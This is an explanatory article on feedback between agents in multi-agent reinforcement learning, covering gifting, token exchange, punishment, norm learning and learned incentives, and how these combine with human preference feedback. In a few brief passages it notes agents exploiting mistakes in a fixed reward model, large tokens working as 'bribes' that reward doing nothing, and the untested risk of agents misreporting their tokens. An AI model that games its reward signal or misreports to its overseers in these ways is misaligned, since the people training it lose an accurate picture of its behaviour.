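# Feedback between agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and how it combines with human feedback

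## Background: several learners, and the ways feedback reaches them

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, through rewards. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, receives a numerical reward that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several agents in a shared environment. They might be a fleet of taxis, the players of a football team, or a few language models working on one problem.

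In the simplest setup, agents learn only from the environment reward, the score from the task itself. Agents can also reward, advise or criticise one another, and a person can do the same to any of them. Whether agent and human feedback can work together depends a good deal on what each changes inside the agent that receives it, and describing those changes precisely requires some notation.

### Markov games and the policy gradient

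The usual model of several agents in one environment is the Markov game. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, define it for $N$ agents by five ingredients:

- a set of states $S$;
- for each agent $i$, a set of actions $A_i$, so that one choice by every agent makes up a joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_N)$;
- a transition function $P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$, the probability that the joint action leads from state $s$ to state $s'$;
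- for each agent, a reward function $R_i(s, \mathbf{a})$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

At each step, all the agents act, the environment moves to a new state, and each agent receives its own reward. Agent $i$'s reward depends on the joint action, which includes the actions of all the other agents. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses nearly the same definition for agents that are language models.

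Each agent has a policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid s)$, which gives the probability of taking action $a_i$ in state $s$. In practice an agent often sees only part of the state, and its policy then works from that partial observation. Training tries to raise the expected return:

$$J_i = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t R_i(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\Big]$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now adds 8.1 to the return.

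How does an agent improve its policy? One common answer is the policy gradient. The policy is a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and for a single agent the update follows

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(s,a)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\big].$$

The first factor, the Q-value, is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. The second is the direction in which to move the parameters to make $a$ more probable. The update therefore pushes up the probability of each action in proportion to its expected return.

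Most methods subtract a baseline from $Q$, usually the average value of the state, $V(s)$. The difference is the advantage. In a state worth 5, an action worth 7 has an advantage of +2 and becomes more likely, while an action worth 4 has an advantage of −1 and becomes less likely. In a group, each agent runs its own version of this update. Several kinds of feedback work by changing the number that multiplies the gradient, which changes what the agent learns.

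### Why learning in a group is hard

Single-agent methods assume that the environment's rules stay fixed. This assumption fails in a group because each agent's environment includes the other agents, which are also learning. For example, a car may learn to yield at a junction because the other car never does, but this behavior becomes wrong once the other car learns to yield. This problem is called non-stationarity. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), treating the other agents as part of the environment is correct while their policies are frozen, but incorrect when all the agents are changing during training.

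One approach ignores the problem and lets each agent learn independently, but Du and colleagues report that performance then suffers and training often fails to converge. Another treats the whole group as a single decision-maker, which must then choose among a very large number of joint actions, almost ten million for ten agents with five actions each.

The popular compromise is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, a network that estimates values (the critic) takes in the observations and actions of all the agents. Each policy takes in only its own agent's observations, so the agents can act without the critic once training ends. This method requires a central program with access to all the agents' observations and actions during training, which is possible in simulators but not in most practical applications.

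Teams with a common reward also face the problem of credit assignment, which means working out which agents earned the reward when all of them receive the same number. Suppose two robots share a task worth 10 if the first robot digs and 0 if it rests, whatever the second robot does. The first robot digs half the time, so the state is worth 5. On a step where the first digs and the second rests, the ordinary advantage is 10 − 5 = +5 for both, and the update makes the second robot more likely to rest. Such errors cancel out over enough steps, but this can take a great many steps when there are many agents. Du and colleagues link poor credit assignment to "lazy agents", which grow complacent while their teammates do the work.

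A method with the name COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients) repairs the example by giving each agent its own baseline:

$$A_i = Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid s)\, Q\big(s, (a_i', \mathbf{a}_{-i})\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions, which stay fixed while the sum runs over agent $i$'s possible actions. For the first robot, the baseline is 5 and the advantage is +5, as before. The second robot contributed nothing, and the outcome would have been 10 whatever it did, so its baseline is 10 and it gets zero advantage, meaning no credit. COMA needs a central critic to supply the Q-values of joint actions the agents didn't take.

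Non-stationarity and credit assignment remain open problems. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) still names both as what makes cooperation hard. But solving them would not be enough, because agents with separate rewards can learn well and still reach a bad outcome.

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a social dilemma, a situation in which selfish choices leave everyone worse off. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns an agent more whatever the other does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so two agents that follow their own rewards end up with 1 each instead of 3. That outcome is a Nash equilibrium because neither agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. Du and colleagues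 give a football version, in which a crooked manager promises a large sum to the first player who scores an own goal.

Better credit assignment doesn't help here, because each agent already has an accurate account of its own interest, and the problem comes from pursuing it. Some extra mechanism has to change the payoffs or the behaviour, and one candidate is incentives that agents give one another.

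The environment reward does not determine which outcome is best for the group. If one policy gives two agents rewards of 10 and 0 and another gives them 4 and 4, the first has the larger sum, but the second gives the worse-off agent more. Someone has to judge which policy is better, and this is one reason to involve people.

### Learning from human comparisons

People can often recognise good behaviour without being able to write a formula for it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built the method that became standard for exploiting this, and they built it for a single agent. Three processes run side by side:

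1. The agent acts in its environment and produces recordings of its behaviour.
2. A person watches two short clips, each one to two seconds long, and marks which is better, or that they are equally good, or that no comparison is possible.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. The agent's policy then trains on the predicted reward as if it came from the environment.

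The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical rule for paired comparisons. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the rewards that the model predicts for the two clips, summed over their steps. The probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}.$$

Suppose the model gives the first clip a total of 3 and the second a total of 2. The difference is 1, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that the person picks the first clip. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. The loss is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second, which leads to a larger correction to the network. A tie counts as half a choice for each clip.

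Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one answer in ten is random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. This would lower the 0.73 to about 0.71. To ask fewer questions, they trained several reward models and asked about the clips for which the models' predictions varied most, though in some tasks this selection made the results worse.

Between fifteen minutes and five hours of human feedback sufficed for most of the Atari games and simulated robot tasks, and people judged less than 1% of what the agent did. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task with no obvious reward function. Continuing to ask people for feedback during training helped, because an agent can find and exploit mistakes in a fixed reward model.

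Some of the comparisons in these experiments came from a script that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. A simulated rater is easy to run and gives repeatable results, but those results do not carry over directly to people, who can get bored or confused.

The same pipeline now trains language models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the Bradley–Terry version the canonical way to build a reward model. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes how training adds a penalty that keeps the new policy close to a reference policy. It also describes a variant, direct preference optimisation, that skips the reward model and adjusts the policy directly from the comparisons.

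Two properties of the formula matter for groups of agents. First, it uses only the difference between the two clips' totals, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats a reward model as a proxy for the rater's judgement, with no absolute scale. If its output is simply added to an environment reward, the two may be badly proportioned. Second, the formula assumes that a single score can rank everything, so it cannot represent the preferences of a rater, or a panel of raters, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The formula works the same way whether the labels come from a person or another AI system.

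### Ratings, corrections and instructions

People can give other kinds of feedback besides comparisons. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and classifies feedback along nine dimensions. The most useful dimension here is intent, which separates evaluating, instructing and describing from feedback a person gives without meaning to. In the paper's running example, the owner of a household robot can rate the way it cleaned a table, tell it to use a different cleaner, or explain that wooden surfaces of this type always need a special one. The owner can also give feedback unintentionally by grimacing.

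Several of these forms of feedback can be used to train the same reward model. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained a model on ratings from 1 to 10 by penalising the squared difference between the predicted reward and the rating. They converted each correction into a comparison in which the corrected behaviour is preferred to the original, then applied the Bradley–Terry loss. With simulated raters in ten environments, descriptions that assign a value to a type of situation generally did best, although demonstrations did best in a swimming task. Comparisons may dominate current practice more because they are convenient than because they work better.

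*Reinforcement learning with human advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) uses "feedback" only for signals about past actions and "guidance" for signals about future ones. The broader usage of "feedback" covers both, which makes some signals easier to classify. For example, a correction indicates both that the last action was wrong and what a better one would be.

### What counts as inter-agent feedback

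In inter-agent feedback, one agent, the giver, responds to the behaviour or situation of another, the receiver, by sending a signal that changes what the receiver does or learns. The signal has a fixed form, such as a number, a suggested action, a list of values or a written verdict. *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis, sorts what agents pass to one another into actions, reward signals, Q-values and recorded experience, and notes that the source can be a human or an artificial agent. The survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) has a similar list and adds distillation, in which a student agent learns from a teacher agent's knowledge.

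The definition excludes two other influences on what agents do. One is ordinary observation. An agent that sees a teammate turn left may well turn right, but the teammate sent it nothing. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), which catalogues the actions of AI agents, also lists monitoring a peer separately from receiving its feedback, messaging it, and recommending an action to it.

The other is a training signal that a central program computes. COMA's advantage is specific to each agent and changes what that agent learns, but no agent sends it. Computing a central signal requires access to every agent's data, and the signal stops when training stops. A signal from a peer can continue after deployment, but it can be mistaken or serve the giver's reward at the receiver's expense. The word "critic" can refer to either source. In centralised training it means a value-estimating network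 inside the training program, while in work on language models it often means a separate agent that gives inter-agent feedback by writing criticism.

### Four places where feedback can enter

Two reviews from 2020 classify outside information by where it acts on a learner. *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three stages inside the agent: the reward update, internal processing and action selection. The information may come from a person, another agent or stored data. Najar and Chetouani distinguish four stages (reward, value function, policy and decision), but the value function and policy both belong to internal processing, so the two schemes largely agree. In both, written advice has to be converted into a number, a rule or an action before the agent can use it, whereas a language model can read the advice directly.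 The text an agent reads is therefore a fourth entry point, alongside the reward, the internal computation and the choice of action.

**Reward.** Bignold and colleagues describe an experiment called Sophie's Kitchen, in which an agent earned a reward for baking a cake. A human observer could adjust the reward by drawing a green bar for praise or a red one for punishment, and the bar's length set the amount. Najar and Chetouani write the general case as $R' = R + R^h$, where $R^h$ is the reward from the human. A teammate's incentive can replace $R^h$ in the same equation. The learner can't tell from the sum who contributed what. If a person adds 1 and a teammate subtracts 1, the learner receives the same reward as if neither had given feedback.

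Feedback can replace or narrow an agent's choice of action, and the agent then learns from what happens next. In one case, a human trainer used speech and gesture to tell a simulated robot which action to take while it learned to clean a table. In Torrey and Taylor's teacher–student framework, a trained agent advises a beginner, and its suggestions override the beginner's choices until it has given a fixed amount of advice.

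Feedback can enter a learner's **internal computation**. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) replaced the advantage in the policy gradient with a human trainer's signal of +1, 0 or −1. They chose the advantage because it shrinks as good actions become the norm, just as people stop praising behaviour once it becomes routine, whereas a reward function would keep rewarding it. With ten to fifteen minutes of live feedback, their agent learned simple tasks in the game Minecraft. Agents can also influence each other's internal computation by sending Q-values, which the receiver combines with its own. Similarly, Knox and Stone fitted a model $\hat{H}$ of a human trainer's signals and added it, with a weight $\beta$, to the learner's values, giving $Q' = Q + \beta\hat{H}$.

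This entry point overlaps with the previous one. Knox and Stone also tried using this sum only when the agent chose an action, leaving its stored values unchanged. The important difference is whether the influence remains after the adviser has gone.

Feedback can reach a language model as text. When a person types a correction, it enters the conversation as a user message. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) also delivers an artificial critic's comments as user messages, with the label "Critic feedback" in front. In *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026), all three members of a team receive an evaluator's verdict and repair hint, which remain visible for one cycle.

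Text feedback can change behaviour immediately, without updating the network, and it can also feed into training. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes a model that had to find a path through a grid of obstacles and answered that none existed. A written critique pointed out that one downward move was allowed, and the model's second attempt succeeded. Under ordinary training without critiques, the model got stuck answering "infeasible" for every grid. Later in training with critiques, its first attempts had improved too. The critique came from an automated expert, but a person could have given the same feedback in the same way.

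## Rewards and punishments that agents exchange under fixed rules

In the simplest kind of inter-agent feedback, one agent adds a number to another's reward, as a human trainer can. Designers can fix the rules of such exchanges in advance: how much an agent may give, when it must give, or what it earns for punishing. (Agents can also learn what incentives to give, which takes more machinery.)

### Gifts, and who pays for them

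Gifting gives each agent an extra action that hands reward to others. *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) introduced it with three rules. Under zero-sum gifting, an agent loses as much reward as it gives. Under a fixed budget, each agent can give away up to 40 units of reward per episode without losing any of its own. Under a replenishable budget, an agent also keeps its own reward when it gives, but it gains one unit to give away for every two apples it collects.

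Zero-sum gifts are deducted from the giver's reward and leave the group's total unchanged, so the group can score higher only by doing the task better. If gifts aren't deducted, they create new reward, and agents could score well by giving to one another while neglecting the task. But a zero-sum gift lowers the giver's reward immediately, so a selfish agent will keep giving only if it gets something back later.

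Lupu and Precup tested the three rules in Harvest, a simulated orchard where ten agents each earn a reward of 1 for every apple they eat. Apples regrow faster when other apples remain nearby, and a patch with none left stays bare for the rest of the episode. Each agent gains by eating quickly, but if all do so, the apples run out, which is known as the tragedy of the commons. Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent for 25 steps, leaving more apples for everyone else.

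Without gifts, returns collapsed between roughly episodes 1,500 and 3,500 of training. They recovered once the agents had learned to reduce their own numbers with the beam. Free gifts did not prevent the collapse. With zero-sum gifts, performance dipped only slightly, and the agents reached their best returns nearly 2,000 episodes earlier.

Generosity explains only part of this. Early in training, agents choose many actions at random, so they often give by accident, and under the zero-sum rule each gift lowers the giver's own reward. Gifts reach only agents within range, so an agent can avoid this loss by using the beam to remove whoever stands in front of it. Lupu and Precup argue that this taught the agents to aim the beam before they needed it. They also found some real restraint. When they disabled both the beam and the gifts and re-ran saved agents, those trained under the zero-sum rule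 had become greedy more slowly. By the end of training, though, agents under every rule had almost stopped giving.

### How gifts change which equilibrium agents reach

*Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021) analysed zero-sum gifts in a simpler game, the Stag Hunt. Two agents each choose to hunt or to forage. If both hunt, each gets 2. An agent that forages gets 1 whatever the other does. An agent that hunts alone gets −2, −6 or −10 in the low-, medium- and high-risk versions. Hunting together and foraging together are both Nash equilibria, but both agents do better by hunting together.

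The equilibrium that two learners reach depends on their starting policies. If the other agent hunts with probability $p$, hunting in the medium-risk game gives an average reward of $2p - 6(1-p) = 8p - 6$, which beats foraging only if $p$ is above 7/8. Two agents that start by hunting half the time will therefore learn to forage. The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting policies from which learning leads to that equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, the basin of the better equilibrium is small, and it shrinks as the risk grows.

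Wang and colleagues then let each of the $N$ agents give away an amount $g_i$, which the others share equally. This changes agent $i$'s payoff by

$$\sigma_i = -g_i + \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} g_j .$$

If the agents play only once, an agent always gets more reward by making a move without a gift than by making the same move with one. No equilibrium therefore includes gifts, and Wang and colleagues proved that adding gifts leaves the game's pure equilibria (those in which no agent randomises) unchanged. Gifts can only affect which of these equilibria the agents reach, so they cannot make cooperation an equilibrium in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where the only equilibrium is mutual defection.

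They can help in the Stag Hunt. Calculations from many starting policies showed that gifts enlarge the basin of the hunting equilibrium, and that larger gifts enlarge it more. Wang and colleagues also trained agents with neural networks and a gift size of 10, running each game 1,024 times from random starting points:

| Game | Runs ending in joint hunting, no gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 0.0% | 19.0% |
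| Medium risk | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| Low risk | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Medium risk, four agents | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| Medium risk, ten rounds | 0.0% | 19.7% |

The relative gain is large, but about four in five two-agent runs still ended in foraging. When risk was low, gifts were slightly harmful, perhaps because the extra actions make exploration harder.

Wang and colleagues explain the benefit as protection against risk, because a gift of 10 turns a lone hunter's −6 into +4. This can't be the whole explanation, because each agent chooses its move and its gift at the same moment. The gift arrives whatever the receiver did, so it would equally turn a forager's 1 into 11 and make hunting no more attractive relative to foraging. In the one-shot game, the benefit must come from how learning proceeds while the agents are still trying out gifts.

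Gifts can do more when they depend on the receiver's behaviour. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces LASE, a zero-sum gifting method in which each agent gives more to those who have helped it more. To measure this help, the giver estimates its own expected return given what the other agent did, then subtracts the average over what that agent might have done. This resembles COMA's baseline, but it measures the other agent's effect on the giver. With two agents, the giver divides the result by the gap between the best and worst cases.

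Suppose the other agent's cooperation is worth 10 to the giver and its defection is worth 4. If the giver expected each with equal probability, the baseline is their average, 7. After cooperation, it gives (10 − 7)/6, or half, of its reward. After defection, the result is negative, so it gives nothing. Kong and colleagues calculated that such agents settle on cooperating more than half the time in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The formula sets the size of each gift, so an agent can't learn to stop giving as the agents in Harvest did.

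### Tokens that call for an answer

Mutual acknowledgment token exchange (MATE) lets the receiver reply. Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe a protocol that runs after every step of the game:

1. Each agent checks whether its situation is at least as good as it expected. It computes $r + \gamma V(\text{next}) - V(\text{now})$, where $r$ is its environment reward and $V$ its own estimate of future reward. If the result is zero or more, it sends a token of fixed size $x$ to every neighbour.
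2. A neighbour that receives a token adds $x$ to its own environment reward and makes the same check. If the result is zero or more, it answers with $+x$. If the result is negative, it answers with $-x$.
3. Each agent then learns from its environment reward, plus the largest token it received, plus the smallest answer it received:

$$\hat r_i = r_i + \max(\text{tokens}) + \min(\text{answers})$$

If no tokens or no answers arrive, that term is zero.

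In the Coin game, for example, agents of different colours collect coloured coins. An agent gets a reward of 1 for any coin it takes, but if the coin is another agent's colour, that other agent loses 2. Suppose the token is worth 1 and, for simplicity, that expected future rewards are zero. If agent A takes B's coin, A's check gives +1 and it sends a token. B's check gives −2 + 1 = −1. Because this is negative, B replies with −1, and it sends no token of its own. A ends up with 1 − 1 = 0, so it no longer gains anything from taking B's coin. If A takes a coin of its own colour instead, each agent sends a token and gets a positive reply. A ends up with 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and B with 2.

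Taking the minimum of the answers prevents satisfied neighbours from outvoting one that the agent has harmed. If three neighbours answer +1, +1 and −1, the sum is +1, but the minimum is −1.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents with MATE learned to cooperate, while agents with zero-sum or replenishable-budget gifts learned to defect. MATE also did best in the Coin game with two and four agents. In Harvest with six agents, the other methods did about as well as MATE. With twelve, every group except the MATE group became greedier again as training went on. MATE's check has to look ahead. When Phan and colleagues replaced it with a comparison between the latest reward and the average so far, the agents in the prisoner's dilemma went back to defecting.

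In Harvest, where agents exchange tokens only with those nearby, one agent that ignored the protocol did no measurable damage, and performance stayed fairly steady when up to 40% of messages failed. In the four-agent Coin game, where every agent exchanges tokens with every other, cooperation fell when one agent ignored the protocol or when 10% of messages failed.

The size of the token matters even more. In the four-agent Coin game, agents with tokens of 0.25, 0.5, 2 or 4 collected less total reward than agents acting at random. Only a token of 1 worked well. A large token fails because it can outweigh an agent's loss. In the worked example with $x = 4$, B's check after losing its coin gives −2 + 4 = 2, so B answers +4 instead of punishing A. Phan and colleagues call this a "bribe". Agents that do nothing can also pass the check and reward each other for it. In Harvest, a token of 4 left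 most agents with too little reason to gather apples.

Both problems arise because tokens, like free gifts, are not deducted from the sender's reward. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) keeps the fixed token size when it applies MATE to quantum learners. Mizuno, Namikoshi and Sakurai argue in *Social Influence-Based Mutual Acknowledgement Token Exchange (Student Abstract)* that hand-tuned token values adapt poorly to changing environments.

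### Agreeing on the size of a token

Altmann, Winter and colleagues (2024), in *MEDIATE*, first measured how much the token's value matters. A token of 1 worked in the ordinary Coin game but failed when they scaled the game's rewards down. Two agents cooperated well when both used a token of 1 or both used a token of 2, but they cooperated less when one used 1 and the other used 2. The agent with the larger token has more influence over the other's learning. Agents therefore need to agree on a token value that suits the game.

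MEDIATE handles these two requirements separately. Each agent starts with a token of 0.1 and adjusts it after every ten episodes, according to how its estimate of future reward has changed:

$$\Delta T_i = 0.1 \times \frac{V_{\text{new}} - V_{\text{old}}}{V_{\text{old}}} \times |r_{\min}|$$

Here $V_{\text{old}}$ and $V_{\text{new}}$ are the agent's typical value estimates before and after, and $r_{\min}$ is the lowest reward it has ever received. If its estimate rises from 2 to 2.5 and its lowest reward was −2, the token grows by 0.1 × 0.25 × 2 = 0.05. The last factor scales the token to the game's rewards. A token can't fall below zero.

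The agents then compute the average of their tokens without revealing them, using a cryptographic method called additive secret sharing. An agent with a token of 1 might split it into 5, −7 and 3, keep one part and send the others to two neighbours. Each agent adds up the parts it holds and announces only the sum. Adding the announced sums gives the total of all the tokens, which the agents divide by their number to get the average. In the synchronised version of MEDIATE, each agent replaces its own token with this average before the next adjustment. In the isolated version, each agent keeps adjusting its private token and uses the average only in exchanges.

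Altmann and colleagues compared these versions with fixed tokens and with other methods. For the Coin games, the table shows the share of coins agents took that were their own colour, and for Harvest, the group's total reward.

| Method | Two-agent Coin, small rewards | Six-agent Coin | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEDIATE, synchronised | 0.93 | 0.50 | 1212 |
| MEDIATE, isolated | 0.97 | 0.41 | 1232 |
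| Adjusted tokens, no agreement | 0.86 | 0.18 | 1204 |
| MATE, fixed token of 1 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 1177 |
| Zero-sum gifts | 0.50 | 0.16 | 1230 |
| No exchange | 0.50 | 0.16 | 1220 |

The gain is clearest in the game with small rewards, where a fixed token of 1 is too large. With six agents, most of the gain comes from agreement, and without it agents do barely better than the one in six they would get by ignoring colour. The advantage over MATE is less certain there, because the synchronised version's result has a margin of ±0.16. The methods' results differ little in Harvest, although agents with no exchange did better than agents with MATE.

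MEDIATE still depends on the agents having good and roughly similar value estimates. Altmann and colleagues did not test agents that misreport their tokens. Since each agent's own token stays hidden from the others, a false report would be hard to detect.

### Punishment, and who pays the punisher

A negative answer in MATE is a mild punishment that doesn't reduce the sender's own reward. Punishing others usually reduces the punisher's reward too, which creates a second dilemma on top of the original one. Everyone benefits when somebody punishes defectors, but each agent would rather leave it to others. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem.

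*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) studied punishment in groups of five agents that played the prisoner's dilemma in pairs. After each round, agents could punish. In direct punishment, an agent punishes its partner. In third-party punishment, an agent that took no part in the round punishes one that did. Punishing reduced the punisher's reward by 10 and the target's by 3. If the target had defected, the punisher also received a bonus from the environment, set at either 7 or 12.

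Whether groups learned to cooperate depended on the size of the bounty. With a bounty of 7, punishing a defector meant a net loss of 3, and no group learned to punish or to cooperate. This was true even of groups whose agents could see one another's reputations and choose partners accordingly, which in theory rewards responsible punishers. With a bounty of 12, punishing a defector meant a net gain of 2, and every group learned to cooperate.

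Direct punishment therefore helps cooperation, provided that agents benefit from punishing, but the effect was slow to appear. For roughly the first 140 episodes, agents often punished cooperators, which discouraged cooperation. They then learned that they benefited from punishing defectors, and cooperation rose quickly at around episode 350.

Groups with third-party punishment cooperated more than groups with only direct punishment, and groups with both kinds cooperated most and soonest. But groups with only direct punishment earned the most in total, and groups with both kinds earned the least. Agents with third-party punishment never completely stopped punishing cooperators, and having both kinds doubled the opportunities to do so. A high rate of cooperation is therefore a poor measure of how well a group is doing unless it is considered together with the reward lost through punishment.

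The result also depends on help from outside the group. The environment identified which agents deserved punishment and provided the reward for punishing them. A group without a central authority would have to do both itself.

### Learning what the group disapproves of

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), agents learn from one another which behaviour to punish. Every agent sees a public record of all punishments in the group, but not the other agents' rewards or policies. The record also includes occasions when one agent could have punished another and didn't, which count as approval.

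From this record, each agent trains a classifier, a network that looks at a scene and predicts whether the group would punish the agent in it. The agent then receives an internal bonus or penalty for its own punishing:

- If it punishes where the classifier gives a probability of disapproval of at least one half, it gets a bonus.
- If it punishes where the probability is lower, it gets a penalty, which was twice the bonus in the main experiments.
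- If it doesn't punish, it gets neither.

The bonus takes the place of Dasgupta and Musolesi's bounty, and the classifier takes the place of their environment's knowledge of who had defected.

Vinitsky and colleagues tried the method in two games. In one, sixteen agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Berries of a given colour grow faster the more of the field that colour covers, so the group does best by planting a single colour. Half the agents get double reward from red berries and the other half from green, so their interests conflict over which colour to plant. Each agent also has an incentive to eat rather than plant. In the other game, apples grow only if agents concentrate on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution.

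An agent's colour shows what work it did last, or is grey if it has recently eaten instead of working. Agents punish each other with a beam. One hit freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second hit soon afterwards reduces its reward by 10.

In both games, groups with the classifier were more likely to settle on one colour or one kind of pollution, and they earned more even after subtracting the penalties they received. The number of punishments stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the cleaning game, so the improvement must have come from a change in whom the agents punished.

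Public information also helped, since agents that learned only from the punishments they saw themselves did better than ordinary learners but worse than agents using the full method. The classifier also had to stop learning after 50 million steps, because when it kept learning, the group's earnings rose early and then fell. One possible reason is that once a behaviour has disappeared, the classifier gets no more examples of it and stops classifying it as something the group disapproves of.

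Nothing in this process checks whether the norm is a good one. The classifier learns what agents punish, and agents earn bonuses for punishing the same things, so a chance pattern in early, mostly random behaviour can grow into a rule. This happened in the berry game, where some groups settled on blue, a colour that none of the agents preferred. The norm had some use, because a blue field grows faster than a mixed one, but an average berry is worth one and a half times as much to the group in an all-red or all-green field as in a blue one.

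Vinitsky and colleagues accept the objection and say that in some games the method might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms. They consider this an advantage for researchers who model human societies, since real norms can also be arbitrary or unjust. But it is a serious weakness for anyone who wants the agents to behave well, because agents get punished for abandoning a bad norm.

People might be able to correct such a norm, since Vinitsky and colleagues point out that humans could use the same channel as the agents. For example, a human driver and a self-driving car can both honk at bad driving. The experiments included no people, however. The design would also limit a person's influence, because one person's disapproval would be a few entries in a record filled mostly by agents. After the classifier stops learning, a person could still punish an agent directly, but could no longer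 change which behavior the group's members earn bonuses for punishing.

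## Incentives that agents learn to give

Fixed tokens and bounties work only when a designer picks the right size. Agents could instead learn how much reward to give, to whom and for what. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for this and a small game that shows why the problem is hard.

In the two-player version of this game, the Escape Room, both agents start between a lever and a door. An agent that pulls the lever loses 1, which lets the other agent walk through the door and gain 10. An agent that moves when nobody pulls the lever also loses 1. The best possible total is 9, but the agent at the lever ends with −1 and would have done better by staying put. If the agent at the door gives its partner 2 of its reward, it keeps 8 and the partner ends with +1, which makes pulling the lever worthwhile.

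### Why a "give reward" action fails

The simplest approach is to add a gifting action, as in the Harvest experiments. Suppose one agent pulls the lever by chance early in training. The door opens whether or not the other agent gives anything, so the other agent gets 10 if it gives nothing and 8 if it gives 2. Ordinary reinforcement learning compares returns within an episode, where the gift only lowers the giver's return.

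The giver benefits later, once the receiver has learned to pull the lever more often. That learning usually takes many updates over several episodes, and the giver's learning rule doesn't connect the later gain to the earlier gift. The same delay may help explain why the agents in Harvest eventually almost stopped giving.

### Learning through the receiver's update

Yang and colleagues' method, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), gives each agent two networks, an ordinary policy and an incentive function. The incentive function takes in the agent's own observation and the other agents' actions, and outputs a reward between zero and a fixed maximum for each other agent. Training repeats four steps.

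1. The agents play an episode. Receiver $j$ gets its environment reward plus whatever the others pay it:

$$r_j = r_j^{\text{env}} + \sum_{i \neq j} r_{\eta_i}^{\,j}(o_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i})$$

Here $\eta_i$ stands for the parameters of agent $i$'s incentive function, $o_i$ for its observation and $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ for the other agents' actions.

2. The receiver updates its policy parameters $\theta_j$ with an ordinary policy gradient, where $\delta$ is the step size and $G_t$ is the return from step $t$ onwards, payments included:

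$$\hat\theta_j = \theta_j + \delta \sum_t \nabla_{\theta_j} \log \pi_j(a_t \mid o_t)\, G_t$$

Because $G_t$ contains the payments, the new policy $\hat\theta_j$ depends on $\eta_i$.

3. The agents play a second episode with their updated policies. This episode shows the giver how the receiver behaves after learning from the payments.

4. The giver adjusts its incentive function to raise $J_i$, its own environment return in the second episode. The chain rule splits the gradient into two factors for each receiver:

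$$\nabla_{\eta_i} J_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \big(\nabla_{\eta_i} \hat\theta_j\big)^{\top}\, \nabla_{\hat\theta_j} J_i$$

The first factor measures how a slightly different reward would have changed the receiver's update. The second measures how a change in the receiver's policy would affect the giver's return. Multiplying them gives the link between the reward and the giver's return that the "give reward" action lacks.

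As a hypothetical example, suppose a receiver pulls the lever half the time, and one extra unit of reward for pulling would raise that by two percentage points after a single update. A pull is worth 10 to the giver, so the extra unit adds 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 to the giver's return in the second episode. But the giver gives up the extra unit every time the receiver pulls, which averages 0.5. If that full amount counted against the giver, it would learn to give less, even though hundreds of such updates would eventually increase its return greatly.

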